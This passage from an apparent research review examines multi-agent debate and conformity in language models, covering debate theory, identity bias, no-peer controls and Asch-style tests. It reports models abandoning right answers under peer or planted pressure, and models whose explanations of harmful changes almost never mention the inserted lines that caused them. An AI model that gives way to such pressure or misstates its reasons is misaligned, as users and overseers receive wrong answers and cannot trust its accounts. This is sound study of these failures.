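| 2 | 23.0% | 0.5 |
| 3 | 34.6% | 0.6 |
| 4 | 25.9% | 0.7 |
| 5 | 7.8% | 0.8 |

A single debate can therefore move the copies anywhere from 0.3 to 0.8. On average it moves them nowhere. Five copies that are each right with probability 0.6 give three right answers on average, and (3 + 3)/10 is 0.6 again. The next round starts from the new counts, and the same argument applies to it. If *p*ₜ is the belief in the right answer after round *t*, then

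E[*p*ₜ | everything up to round *t* − 1] = *p*ₜ₋₁.

This is the martingale property. A coherent reasoner's probabilities also have it from the reasoner's own point of view, but an onlooker who knew the right answer would expect good evidence to move the reasoner toward it. In the model of debate, even that onlooker should expect no movement toward it on average.

The five answers are random draws from a belief the copies already had, so they add no new information about the question. An ideal reasoner who knew where the answers came from would ignore them. The copies in the model defer because they treat the answers as evidence.

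Deference of this kind can produce complete agreement without any gain in accuracy. In an extreme case, copies keep no belief of their own, and each repeats one of the previous round's five answers, picked at random. Eventually all five repeat a single original answer, and nothing can change after that. The expected share of right answers stays at 0.6 throughout, so the unanimous answer is right in 60% of debates, while a vote on the five original answers would have been right in 68%. Copies that keep their counts lose less accuracy. After one round of the example in the table, a vote among them is right 66.7% of the time, compared with 68.3% before.

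The proof requires each copy's belief to equal the average belief of the copies it reads. This condition holds when identical copies all read one another. If each reads only its neighbours, their beliefs can diverge, and the result no longer applies to each copy individually.

As the model predicts, the average accuracy of the individual copies stayed nearly flat from the first debate round to the fifth on most of the tests. However, those figures exclude the change from the copies' original answers to the first round. Individual copies of Qwen solved 81% of the arithmetic problems before any debate and 54% after one round. On school mathematics, their accuracy fell from 87% to 77%. The model does not explain these drops, since a neutral process would not cause them. Responses were limited to 512 tokens, so some copies may have run out of room while discussing the others' solutions.

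Choi and colleagues also tried to bias the debate toward the truth. In one version, a copy kept its answer if it matched the previous round's majority. In another, it adopted the majority's answer 30% of the time. Both raised Qwen's two-round average to about 76%, just below the plain vote they imitated. A third version used the answer key to freeze any copy as soon as it answered correctly, and reached 83% after five rounds. No one could use this method in practice, and it gave each copy several attempts, but the result suggests that copies often reach the right answer during a debate and then abandon it.

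### When copies can check an argument

In the counting model, a right answer's only advantage is the number of copies that give it. Real copies also read each other's reasoning, so a copy that had called 8,051 prime can multiply 83 by 97 and see that it was wrong, even if every other copy agreed with it.

Yoa, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate*, discuss the martingale result alongside a rival theory by Hu and colleagues, in which debate can beat a vote. In Hu and colleagues' theory, every response is evidence about an underlying idea, such as the correct way to read a problem. A copy weighs each idea by how well it fits the question and all the responses so far, and answers accordingly. If at least one response fits the true idea better than it fits any false one, reading it makes the right answer more likely. The two theories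 are compatible because Hu and colleagues assume that the right answer is recognisably better than the alternatives, which the counting model leaves out. Experiments are needed to find out whether copies encounter such answers and recognise them.

Yoa and colleagues conclude that copies should debate only when it is likely to help. In their scheme, one copy answers alone and consults a peer only if the probabilities of the tokens in its answer suggest that it is unsure. Suppose this happens on 30% of questions, the peer has a recognisably right answer half the time, and reading that answer raises the first copy's accuracy by 20 percentage points. Overall accuracy then rises by at least 0.3 × 0.5 × 20, or 3 points. But the proof of this bound assumes that consulting a peer without such an answer does no harm on average, which would be false for a copy that gives way too easily.

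Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Self-Debate*, add the checking of arguments to the counting model. After reading the others, a copy adds *m* further counts on the strength of its own critique, and on average a share *q* of these goes to the right answer. If the copy's counts total *s* and it reads *n* answers, its expected belief in the right answer moves from *p* to

*p* + *m*(*q* − *p*) / (*s* + *m* + *n*).

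Debate now helps when the critique favours the right answer more than the copy already did (*q* > *p*), and does harm when it favours it less. With counts of 3 and 2, five answers to read, and a critique that adds 2 counts and puts 80% of them on the right answer, the expected belief rises from 0.6 to 0.633. A second round like the first adds less than 0.02, because the same critique is added to a larger total count.

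The copies' answers also grow more alike with each round, so the final vote adds less. Together, these two effects would explain why debates often improve for a round or two and then get worse. Liu and colleagues saw this pattern on three of their four sets of mathematics problems.

They then trained models to be better critics. For each training problem, the model wrote several solutions. The software picked one solution for each of the two most common answers and showed the pair to the model in random order. The model read both and solved the problem again, earning a reward for a right answer on either attempt. After this training, one round of debate raised the average accuracy of five copies of Qwen3-8B from 56.7% by vote to 61.6%. For copies trained only to solve problems alone, debate lowered it from 54.2% to 53.6%. These were problems where a careful reader can often find the faulty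 step.

Some newer models seem able to gain from debate without special training. In *When Debate Helps* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the older Qwen2.5-3B behaved as the martingale result predicts, whereas Qwen3-4B beat the vote round after round. In the main comparison, ordinary debate among four copies of Qwen3-4B averaged 74.8% over eight sets of questions, against 71.6% for a vote among 20 copies. Most of that lead came from one set of 60 questions on moral disputes, where debate scored 50% and voting 30%. On the other seven sets, the lead averaged less than one point.

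Zhao and colleagues break down the difference between debate and voting by what the copies had answered at the start. Let *V* be the share of questions the vote gets right, *H* the share where the vote is wrong but at least one copy is right, and *N* the share where no copy is right. Then

gain from debate = *H* × *R* + *N* × *I* − *V* × *L*,

where *R* and *I* are the proportions of *H* and *N* that debate turns into right answers, and *L* is the proportion of *V* that it spoils. Suppose the vote is right on 70% of questions, a minority has the right answer on another 12%, and no copy has it on the remaining 18%. A debate that rescues half of the outvoted right answers gains 6 points. If it also spoils 5% of the questions the vote had right, it loses 3.5 of them again. The more accurate the vote already is, the less there is to rescue and the more there is to spoil. With another model, OLMo3-7B,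 on a set of mathematics problems, a minority had the right answer on 3% to 6% of questions, but debate still lowered accuracy.

They also tested whether copies respond to the quality of an argument or only to its answer. They took a correct and an incorrect line of reasoning from past debates, removed every mention of an answer or an option, and cut the two to the same length. Then they measured how probable each answer became after a copy had read one or the other. For both models and both sets of questions, the odds of the right answer were on average at least seven times as high after the correct reasoning as after the incorrect reasoning. A copy that only counted how many others gave each answer could not have produced this difference, because the answers had been removed. This is some of the best evidence that copies can pool their reasoning as well as defer to one another.

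In the same experiments, average accuracy rose from about 33% to 66% when a copy read three short messages in favour of the right answer. This result is less informative, because a copy that followed its peers whatever they said would show the same improvement.

### When confidence tracks correctness

A copy that can't check an argument may still have reason to trust one peer's answer more than another's. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, had each copy state its confidence from 0 to 10 along with its answer. In their version of the counting model, a confident answer counts more than a hesitant one. They prove that if confident answers are more often right, the expected belief in the right answer rises from round to round.

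In the example with counts of 3 and 2, suppose right answers come with enough confidence to count fully, while wrong ones count half. The expected belief after one round is then about 0.66 instead of 0.6. The extra 0.06 comes from the copies' knowledge of how likely each is to be wrong, which an answer without a stated confidence leaves out.

Untrained models tend to be overconfident, so Zhu and colleagues first trained theirs to report confidence accurately and to use the confidence figures they received from others. With this training, debate beat a vote in 15 of 16 comparisons across two models and eight sets of questions, usually by a point or two. The vote appears to have used the original, untrained models, and the training also rewarded right answers, so some of the gain may not come from sharing confidence. Another variant started by drawing ten answers and keeping the five that differed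 most. With this change, the chance that at least one of Qwen's opening answers was right rose from 79% to 91%, and combining it with stated confidence gave some of the best results.

### Removing the names

A debate prompt usually tells a copy which answer is its own and which came from another agent. When both agents are copies of one model, the label is no evidence of which answer is better, so any effect it has is a sign that the copy is responding to something other than evidence.

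Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) used this to measure deference in *When Identity Skews Debate*. They had five copies debate, each reading only one peer's answer, and looked at the cases where a copy and its peer had disagreed. Conformity is the proportion of these cases in which the copy switches to the peer's answer, and obstinacy is the proportion in which it keeps its own. The two need not add up to 100%, since a copy can also change to a third answer.

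In the counting model, now with separate weights for a copy's own answer and its peer's, the gap between conformity and obstinacy splits into two parts:

gap = (*b*ₚ − *b*ₛ) / *T* + (*w*ₚ − *w*ₛ) / *T*.

Here *b*ₚ and *b*ₛ are the copy's earlier counts for the peer's answer and its own, *w*ₚ and *w*ₛ are the weights it gives those answers because of whose they are, and *T* is its new total count. The difference in belief depends on the content of the answers, so a copy that already half believed the peer's answer has good reason to adopt it. Choi and colleagues call the difference in weights identity bias.

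The two parts are hard to tell apart in any one disagreement, but over many disagreements between identical copies, the difference in belief cancels out. Suppose one copy says X, the other says Y, and X has the better argument. The copy under study is equally likely to have said either. If only content moves it, it stays if it said X and switches if it said Y. It should therefore switch as often as it stays, however good or bad the arguments are, so the expected gap is zero. Any average lean toward "peer" or "self" must come from the label. This reasoning assumes only that the copies are interchangeable, so it would hold even if the counting model were wrong.

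To check, Choi and colleagues removed the names. The copy read the same two answers in random order, with nothing to show which was its own. The table gives the gap on 272 professional medicine questions from MMLU, a widely used collection of exam questions.

| Model | Gap with names | Gap without names |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.608 | 0.024 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.435 | 0.027 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.236 | 0.036 |
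| Llama3.1-8B | 0.151 | −0.157 |
| Mistral-7B | −0.082 | −0.067 |

With names, copies of Qwen2.5-32B switched to the peer's answer in 80% of disagreements and kept their own in 19%. Without names, they switched in 51% and kept their own in 49%. Almost all of their preference for the peer's answer therefore came from the words that identified it as a peer's.

Names pushed copies toward the peer's answer in 18 of the 20 combinations of five models and four question sets. Both exceptions were Mistral, which leaned toward its own answers on school mathematics. The effect grew in a second round of debate. Two of the gaps without names, Llama's in the table and Mistral's on school mathematics, were as large as −0.157, although by symmetry they should be near zero. Chance or some unnoticed asymmetry in the prompts must explain them, so the study's smaller effects warrant some caution.

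One debate gives an example of a copy following a label. The copies were asked why a seven-month-old on cow's-milk formula still had diarrhoea after a bowel infection. One copy of Llama correctly answered that the child temporarily lacked lactase, the enzyme that digests milk sugar. Its peer also argued that milk sugar was the problem, but inconsistently chose "fructose intolerance". With names, the first copy repeated its own correct argument, noted that the other agent had suggested a problem with milk sugar, and then switched to fructose intolerance, which neither copy's reasoning supported. Without names, it compared the two arguments and kept the right answer.

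Removing the names also reduced harmful switches more than useful ones for Qwen2.5-32B on the medical questions. Copies that had been right switched to a wrong peer's answer 64% less often, while copies that had been wrong switched to a right peer's answer only 15% less often. Most of the harmful switches therefore depended on the label, while most of the useful ones did not. The useful switches may not have depended on the peer's argument either, since a copy that rereads the question may reach the right answer by itself.

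Despite this, the groups' accuracy hardly changed. Choi and colleagues explain that removing names takes away a distortion without adding evidence, so the martingale result still applies. A final vote can also hide individual changes, because one copy's switch often doesn't change the majority. Someone who looked only at the groups' scores would have missed the deference.

Names can be useful when agents differ in what they know. But when Choi and colleagues gave copies of Qwen2.5-7B different roles and asked them medical questions, the copies adopted the answer of a peer described as a doctor less often (in 52% of disagreements) than that of a peer described as a general assistant (64%). The two roles were about equally accurate, as one would expect, since both used the same weights.

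### How much weight to give an equal

Philosophers have long discussed what to do when an epistemic peer, someone with the same evidence and abilities as you, disagrees with you. Real people are never exactly matched, so you can always suspect that the other person is a little more tired or less clever. A second copy of an AI with the same weights and context is as close to an equal as a reasoner can have.

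Adam Elga defended what he called the equal weight view in his 2007 essay *Reflection and Disagreement*. Before you and a peer think about a question, you can estimate how likely you are to be right if you disagree. True peers are equally likely to be right. Elga holds that you should keep that estimate once you do disagree, and not revise it because of the disputed reasoning. If exactly one of you must be right, you should both give each answer a probability of 1/2.

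He supports this by asking what would happen if you favoured your own view whenever you disagreed with a peer. After a hundred disagreements, you would conclude that you had been right in most of them and were therefore the better judge, without having checked a single answer. This reasoning is plainly absurd for copies, since two of them would each conclude that it was more reliable than the other, although both run on the same weights.

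Thomas Kelly objects that this leaves out the quality of the reasoning. In his view, what you should believe after a disagreement depends on what the original evidence supports, as well as on the fact that a peer reads it differently. The copy that has found the factors of 8,051 has a proof that the number isn't prime, and its peer has only overlooked something. It would be odd if both now had to consider the number 50% likely to be prime.

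Kelly also points out that two peers can both misjudge the evidence. Suppose the evidence supports a probability of 0.3, and they arrive at 0.7 and 0.9. If they split the difference, they agree on 0.8, but agreeing does not make 0.8 reasonable to believe. Copies are especially prone to this because they share so many of their errors. A defender of the equal weight view can reply that it is only a rule for responding to disagreement and was never meant to correct a bad starting point.

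A stronger reply to the example of the factors is that a mistaken copy may find its own reasoning just as convincing as a correct copy does, so "trust whoever reasoned better" is hard advice to follow. How hard it is depends on the question. Anyone can multiply 83 by 97, and once both copies have done so, they no longer disagree. In a long medical or legal argument, a flawed step may look as good as a sound one, and in that case the equal weight view is a sensible protection against overconfidence.

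Elga's and Kelly's views both imply that the copies defer too much in the experiments with names. On Elga's view, a copy that sides with its peer in 80% of disagreements gives an equal far more than equal weight. On Kelly's, a copy should move toward the better reasoning, which is the peer's no more often than its own. The two views differ when the names are removed. Neither a copy that settled every disagreement by tossing a coin nor one that always picked the better argument would show a gap, but only the second would satisfy Kelly. To distinguish them, researchers have to look at which answers the copies choose, or test their response to the reasoning alone, as Zhao and colleagues did.

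Kelly accepts that when many peers have independently reached the same conclusion, their number can outweigh your own reading of the evidence. But when one copy disagrees with ninety-nine others that have the same weights and context, the ninety-nine may all share one error, and a single checkable argument against their conclusion can outweigh all their votes.

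## Changes of answer that need no peer

When a copy in a debate drops its answer for a peer's, it may do so because of the peer or because it has had a second attempt at the question. People often change an answer on a second reading, even when they are alone. To find out what the peers contributed, an experimenter needs a no-peer control, a run in which the same copy reconsiders the same answer without seeing anyone else's.

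### Second thoughts without peers

Hao and colleagues built such a control into the study mentioned earlier, in which five GPT-4o copies disagreed on 1,048 of 4,900 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Records were missing for eight of the 1,048. On the rest, each copy answered again in three separate sessions that started from its first answer. In one session it saw only that answer and a request to reconsider. In another it also saw the four other copies' answers, and in the third it saw their reasoning as well. The experimenters did not mention majorities or reliability in any of the prompts.

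This gave 5,200 cases, one for each copy on each question. The copies changed their answers in 37% of cases when they saw nothing from their peers, 47% when they saw the others' answers, and 51% when they saw the reasoning too. A simple request to reconsider therefore produces most of the changes seen in the full debate, though someone who had run only that debate might have attributed all of them to the peers.

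The ten-point difference between 37% and 47% understates how often the peers' answers mattered, because peers can also lead a copy to keep an answer it would otherwise change. In 581 cases, a copy changed its answer when alone but kept it after seeing the others' answers, and in 1,094 cases it did the reverse. Subtracting the percentages captures only the difference between these two counts. Hao and colleagues therefore compared the sessions case by case. Of the 3,277 cases in which a copy kept its answer when alone, it adopted a peer's answer in 960 (29.3%) after seeing the others' answers.

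Even this figure is uncertain, because one reconsideration is a noisy control. On the GPQA Diamond science questions, pairs of identical GPT-4o runs gave different answers 22.4% of the time, so some of the 960 copies might also have changed their answers in a second attempt alone. The wording of the request also matters. Copies changed 8.8% of their answers when asked to answer those questions again, but 16.7% when asked to reconsider.

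How often copies change their answers without seeing peers also varies widely between models. Copies of the newer DeepSeek-V4-Flash disagreed on only 141 of the 4,900 questions, and changed 12% of their answers when they reconsidered alone. Copies of Qwen3-Plus changed 74% when alone but only 48% when they could see one another's answers, so seeing those answers seems to have made them less likely to change their own. Without the control in which copies reconsidered alone, this 48% would have looked like a strong tendency to conform.

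### Changes for better and for worse

A change of answer can be harmful (right to wrong), beneficial (wrong to right) or neither (one wrong answer to another). All three were common among the GPT-4o copies.

| When the copy changed its answer | Harmful | Beneficial | Wrong to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| After reconsidering alone | 452 | 727 | 744 |
| Only after seeing peers' answers | 295 | 349 | 316 |
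| Only after also reading peers' reasoning | 166 | 146 | 175 |

The balance gets worse from row to row, but this does not prove that peers give bad advice. Each row contains only cases that the earlier steps left unchanged, and those steps had probably already corrected the easiest mistakes.

Peers also had few chances to help. Of the copies that began with a wrong answer and kept it when alone, 49% had no peer with the right answer, and only 11% had a majority of peers with it. Hao and colleagues made a fairer comparison by leaving out cases where no peer could have helped and matching the rest on how many peers shared the copy's first answer. In this comparison, seeing the peers' answers led wrong copies to the right answer 33% of the time and right copies to a wrong answer 24% of the time.

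When three of the four peers agreed with a copy and the fourth did not, the copy switched to the dissenter's wrong answer in 6% of cases where it had been right, and to the dissenter's right answer in 19% of cases where it had been wrong. The dissenter gave no reasoning in either case, so a copy that considered only how many peers agreed with it would have switched equally often in both. The copies must sometimes have recognised the right answer, or held their wrong answers less firmly to begin with. The newer models showed no such tendency in the raw counts on MMLU-Pro. After seeing peers' answers, DeepSeek-V4-Flash made 40 beneficial changes and 39 harmful ones, and Qwen3-Plus made 39 and 37.

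The number of peers with the right answer still mattered a great deal. In a further test, Hao and colleagues took 250 questions that GPT-4o had got wrong and showed it invented answers from four peers. It gave the right answer in 6% of cases when none of the peers had it, 14% when one did, 61% when two did and 89% when three did.

The full debate helped individual copies. On the questions where the copies had disagreed, their average accuracy was 36.9% at first, 42.2% after they reconsidered alone and 45.9% after they read one another's reasoning. But the debate did not improve the group's vote any more than reconsidering alone did. A vote on the first answers was right on 76.22% of all 4,900 questions, and a vote after either reconsidering alone or the full debate was right on 77.35%. Compared with reconsidering alone, the debate corrected 107 group answers, made another 107 wrong and used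 57% more tokens.

### Self-correction compared with debate

One round of discussion may be too short for any benefit from peers to appear. In *The Cost of Consensus*, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) gave groups of ten copies three rounds. In the debates, each copy read the answers and shortened reasoning of the nine others. In the self-correction runs, each copy saw only its own previous answer and revised it. A third set of copies read reasoning about unrelated problems, which shows the effect of extra text that has nothing to do with the question. The table shows how often the final vote was right.

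| Test | Model | Self-correction | Debate | Unrelated reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic word problems with large numbers | Qwen2.5-7B | 61.0% | 58.8% | 63.2% |
| | Llama-3.1-8B | 41.0% | 39.3% | 40.3% |
| | Ministral-3-8B | 48.3% | 20.7% | 31.3% |
| Difficult exam questions | Qwen2.5-7B | 66.7% | 60.7% | 65.0% |
| | Llama-3.1-8B | 47.7% | 45.0% | 43.7% |
| | Ministral-3-8B | 65.3% | 62.0% | 65.3% |

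Debate was never the best method, and it used 2.1 to 3.4 times as many tokens as self-correction. For Llama, the differences between the two methods were small enough to be due to chance.

A single copy of Qwen solved 25.6% of the arithmetic problems on its first attempt. A three-round debate more than doubled that, but so did self-correction and unrelated reasoning, so comparing debate only with first attempts would have overstated its benefit. The first prompt limited working to four lines, so much of the gain may have come from having more room to calculate. On the exam questions, one copy of Qwen that was given more room and asked to check its work scored 66.7%, the same as ten self-correcting copies. It used 619 tokens per question, compared with 17,401 for the debate.

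The no-peer control also suggests that peer pressure explains little of the harm done by debate. On the arithmetic problems, Qwen copies abandoned 6.9% of their right answers in the last round of debate, compared with 6.2% when they corrected themselves alone and 7.1% after reading about unrelated problems.

With the larger Qwen2.5-32B, copies abandoned no right answers in the last round of debate, but debate still scored lower than self-correction (58.6% against 63.0%). By the end of the debates, an average of 96.5% of the copies in a group gave the same answer. At least one copy was right on 59.9% of the problems after debate and on 70.0% after self-correction. The copies that worked alone kept finding new right answers, while those that debated had mostly settled on one answer and stopped searching for others.

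Ministral's figures need more caution. In an early run on the exam questions, a 350-token limit cut off 82% of its final debate answers, and debate appeared 26 points worse than self-correction. With the 1,024-token limit used in the table, the gap was 3.3 points. The arithmetic runs kept the 350-token limit, but fewer than 1% of their answers were unreadable, so unfinished answers do not explain Ministral's collapse on that test.

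### A wrong answer from nobody

A copy that changes its answer only after seeing a peer's may be responding to the answer and not to the peer. Hu and Qu (2026), in *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker*, separated the two with a no-speaker condition. They tested six small open models, with between 1.5 and 9 billion weights, on multiple-choice questions from seven sets. Each model answered a question, read six lines that all gave the same wrong answer, such as "The answer is B", and then answered again. The wrong answer was the incorrect option to which the model had given the highest probability. Hu and Qu changed only who, if anyone, the lines came from.

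| What the model read before answering again | Right answers overturned |
|---|---|
| A request to double-check | 10.3% |
| Six neutral reminders, such as to read carefully | 19.7% |
| The wrong answer six times, with no source | 66.5% |
| The wrong answer from "Person 1" to "Person 6" | 57.4% |
| The wrong answer from six named people, in conversational wording | 66.8% |
| The wrong answer from a panel of expert professors | 79.4% |

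The wrong answer had most of its effect even when it was not attributed to anyone. Attributing it to numbered people made it less persuasive on average, and only attributing it to the expert panel clearly made it more persuasive. When the lines named an option that did not exist, the models changed just 15.2% of their right answers, so interruption alone does not explain why they gave up their answers.

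Interruption does play some part, however. When the six unattributed lines gave the correct answer, the models corrected 63.1% of their wrong answers but also abandoned 25.7% of their right answers, which the lines had just confirmed.

The prompt mentions no one to whom a model could defer. An ideal reasoner might still give an unexplained line some weight, since people usually put text in a prompt for a reason, but the models gave it far too much. In a test with two of the models, Hu and Qu added a short phrase describing the source of the wrong answer. The models overturned 97% of their right answers with no description, 99% when the source was "a retrieved reference", and 52% when it was "unrelated random string". The models evidently took the description into account, but a random string is not evidence and should have had no effect.

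Hu and Qu suggest that most of the effect may be informational influence, meaning that the models may treat a stated answer as evidence and weigh it by its source. However, every prompt has an author, so a model trained to help its user may instead take the stated answer as the user's correction. This explanation is less plausible because the models also overturned 67.7% of their right answers when the wrong answer appeared in a "corrupted log", which a user is unlikely to offer as a correction, but it can't be ruled out.

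Repeating a claim can also sway a model as much as a majority does. In the same two models, a single unattributed line overturned 92% of right answers, while one named speaker overturned 51%. Six lines overturned 75% when they repeated the same sentence and 63% when they came from six different speakers. A reasoner who took the speakers for independent witnesses should have found them much more convincing than one sentence repeated six times. Copies of an AI that quote one another can easily produce such repetition from a single original claim.

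Asking a model why it changed its answer reveals little about the cause. When Hu and Qu asked for a justification after harmful changes in the no-speaker condition, 95% of the replies gave reasons related to the subject of the question, and almost none acknowledged the inserted lines.

All six of these models are small and answered without reasoning first. Hao and colleagues tested stronger models with a single peer who gave a wrong answer. They used 500 cases, chosen because GPT-4o seemed easy to mislead on them. GPT-4o adopted the wrong answer 64% of the time when the peer gave only the answer, 78% when the peer added an empty paragraph about how well the answer suited the question, and 87% when the peer gave a plausible but false argument. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the figures were 20%, 12% and 37%. The empty paragraph contains no information, so GPT-4o was deferring to something that only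 looked like an argument, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash was not. But a plausible false argument misled both models, as it often misleads people.

### Resisting error and accepting correction

To keep copies from giving way too easily, Hao and colleagues tried a prompt that told GPT-4o to change its answer only if it could name a concrete reason. They first used the answer key to pick out copies that had begun with the right answer and kept it when alone. Among the fifth of these at the highest risk of giving way, the prompt cut harmful changes from 53% to 39%.

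Nobody has an answer key in practice, so they also trained a simple program to predict which copies would adopt a peer's answer, whether right or wrong. Its predictions were accurate but did not separate good changes from bad. When they gave the prompt to the 20% of copies rated most likely to switch, harmful changes fell by 1.4 percentage points, beneficial ones by 2.1 and changes between wrong answers by 5.5, with no detectable gain in accuracy.

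This problem is general. Hussain and Nielbo (2026), in *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance–Receptivity Frontier*, tested 23 open models with 14 to 70 billion weights each. Each model answered alone, then again after reading that four other AI assistants all gave a different answer. They wrote the assistants' replies themselves, so they could make the four unanimously wrong or unanimously right. They define a model's resistance as the share of its right answers that it keeps when its peers are wrong, and its receptivity as the share of its wrong answers that it corrects when its peers are right.

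On MMLU, the models had an average resistance of 75% and a receptivity of 60%. On SimpleQA, a set of obscure factual questions, resistance was only 18% and receptivity 94%. The models knew few of the SimpleQA answers, so relying on their peers was mostly reasonable, but they gave up the few answers they did know almost as readily. On MMLU, the unanimous wrong group persuaded the steadiest model in 2% of cases and the least steady in 84%. More accurate models gave way less, but larger ones did not.

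Hussain and Nielbo then tried six ways of making the models less conformist. The table shows the changes on MMLU, in percentage points.

| Change to the prompt | Resistance | Receptivity |
|---|---|---|
| One of the four peers gives a different wrong answer | +1.5 | −3.7 |
| Ignore how the others framed their answers | +5.1 | −5.8 |
| Be a confident, independent expert | +4.5 | −9.5 |
| Change only for a specific reason, not because others agree | +4.9 | −10.7 |
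| Reconsider the question on its own merits | +7.9 | −15.3 |
| Work through the question step by step before deciding | +2.6 | +2.2 |

With the first five, the models had to answer immediately, and every gain in resistance came with a larger loss of receptivity. On a graph, these five and the unchanged prompt lie close to a single downward line, and the same was true on GPQA and SimpleQA. Hussain and Nielbo wrote the instruction about specific reasons hoping to improve both, but its results were close to the same line.

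A model that answers immediately has only its own earlier answer and its peers' answers to go on, so it cannot tell a confident group that is right from one that is wrong. An instruction can make the model trust the group less, but the model will then also trust the group less when the group is right.

Whether that is worthwhile depends on how often each case comes up. Let *a* be the share of questions on which a copy is right and its peers are unanimously wrong, and *b* the share on which it is wrong and they are unanimously right. On MMLU, asking the copy to reconsider the question on its merits would change its accuracy by

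0.079*a* − 0.153*b*.

This is positive only if *a* is nearly twice *b*, which is usually not the case for copies of one model. In the earlier example, each copy is right 90% of the time on 70% of yes-or-no questions and 10% of the time on the rest. A copy that disagrees with all four others is then right only about 30% of the time, so *b* is more than twice *a*. If the measured effects carried over, the instruction would lower the lone copy's accuracy in these disagreements by about 8 percentage points. A copy that contradicts four equals and can't check the answer should usually adopt theirs.

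Reasoning first was the exception because it can provide such a check. Over all of MMLU the gains were small enough to be due to chance, so Hussain and Nielbo divided its 57 subjects by whether a student could work out the answers, as in mathematics or physics, or had to remember them, as in history or law. On the 20 subjects where answers can be worked out, resistance rose by 7.2 points and receptivity by 9.6. Neither changed much on the 37 that depend on memory. They made this division after noticing the pattern, which is a weakness, but a rater who knew nothing about the study sorted 56 of the 57 subjects the same way.

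Reasoning did not help on SimpleQA, where there is nothing to work out, or on GPQA, where these models averaged 37% and usually could not complete the argument. On both benchmarks, it raised resistance but lowered receptivity, as the other changes had. Stronger models that can solve GPQA questions might therefore improve on both measures there. Hussain and Nielbo also expect that letting a model look up the answer or run a program would help, but they have not tested this.

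Part of the gain in receptivity may have nothing to do with peers. The models gave their first answers without reasoning and their second after reasoning at length, so they may have corrected some mistakes that they would also have corrected alone. The study had no run in which models reasoned without peers, so we can't separate the effect of peers from the effect of reasoning. This distinction makes little difference to someone who only wants the right answer, but we need it to judge whether the models became better at accepting correction.

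*Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* (2026), by contrast, found that neither step-by-step reasoning nor reflecting before revising reliably reduced harmful changes while preserving beneficial ones. It also found that replacing divided peers with unanimous ones increased harmful changes when the peers were wrong much more than it increased beneficial changes when they were right. This asymmetry does not appear everywhere. In Hu and Qu's no-speaker condition, for example, going from six divided lines to six unanimous ones raised harmful changes by 22 points when the lines were wrong and beneficial changes by 23 points when they were right.

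### Where recent frontier models give way

Most of these experiments used models that are well behind the current best. *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models* (Rajasekaran and Vasileiou, 2026) tested six recent ones, including GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon. It replaced Asch's lines with sentences that had a word missing, such as "the ______ destruction of the rainforest proceeded as scheduled". Each model filled in each of ten sentences 100 times, which showed how often it chose each word on its own. The models then picked from four options, 100 times alone and 100 times after reading that a number of other participants had all chosen a particular word. Asking the question 100 times without peers is a much better control than asking a model to reconsider once.

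The participants always gave whichever word of a chosen pair the model had picked less often when alone. If the model sometimes wrote that word by itself, one participant raised the word's share by 22 percentage points on average, and ten raised it by 49. With ten participants, a word the model had never written gained 30 points if it was close in meaning to the word the model wrote most often, and nothing if its meaning was very different. Going from five participants to ten added less than 3 points. Shifts toward the models' own less common words ranged from 33 points for Claude Opus 5.5 to 73 for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

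Rajasekaran and Vasileiou compare informational influence to the model's shift toward words it already used, and normative influence to its shift toward words it had not used. But if the models were merely conforming, they should also have moved toward the distant words, and none did. When several words suit a blank equally well, as they often do, other people's choices are a sensible guide to the expected one, so the shifts may include a good deal of reasonable adjustment. The experiment had no run in which the prompt stated the same word as the answer without attributing it to anyone, so it can't show how much of the effect depended on the participants. Rajasekaran and Vasileiou suggest that someone could lead a model to a distant answer in small steps, each backed by a few participants, but they did not test this.

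Recent models can also keep their first answers when they exchange arguments about matters of opinion. In *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, Qian (2026) had groups of two or three models discuss 50 political and social questions. Some groups were copies of one model, and others mixed different models, including members of the GPT-5.6 family. In every kind of group, members ended with the option they had first chosen in more than 90% of comparisons.

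Qian also used a control for the arguments, replacing a peer's objection with neutral text of the same length. Two open models, Qwen3.8-27B and Inkling, endorsed their own earlier statements less strongly after the objection than after the neutral text, and the drop was larger for Qwen. The objection itself therefore had some effect, even though the models rarely changed their chosen option.

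## Agreeing in words while still representing another answer

When a copy drops its answer and joins the majority, the others may have persuaded it, or it may only be repeating what they say. Anyone who counts votes needs to know which, because a copy that repeats the majority's answer adds a vote but no judgement of its own. Psychologists often test for this difference in people by asking the same question in public and in private.

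A gap between public and private answers is evidence of normative influence because the value of information does not depend on who is listening. If four colleagues recommend a restaurant, their advice is equally good evidence whether you announce your choice or keep it to yourself. When everything else is the same, the gap

P(joins the majority in public) − P(joins the majority in private)

should therefore be zero for someone who treats the others' answers purely as evidence. Among Deutsch and Gerard's students, sitting in full view of the others accounted for only about one error in six.

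### Named and secret ballots

Bito, Nishimoto and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity*, applied this test to six models. Each model read that it was at a meeting of 20 people who would vote on whether to display a banana or an apple in a room, that it privately preferred the apple, and that four other people all preferred the banana. One version of the prompt announced a named ballot, in which everyone would see each person's vote, and the other announced a secret ballot. The versions differed only in the sentence about the ballot. Bito and colleagues ran each version 120 times and also swapped the fruits, so that a preference for bananas would not be mistaken for conformity.

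GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 and the larger of two Llama 3.1 models voted with their peers more often in the named ballot. GPT-5.1 and the smaller Llama did not, although GPT-5.1 did conform more when the prompt said that the vote would count in its performance review, or that it would keep working with the same people. None of these changes affected the smaller Llama.

In a separate test of informational influence, the prompt stated either that the peers had looked carefully at the room and noted its wall colour and lighting, or that they had not seen it. Every model except the smaller Llama conformed more when its peers had seen the room. Most of the models therefore responded both to what their peers knew and to who would see the vote.

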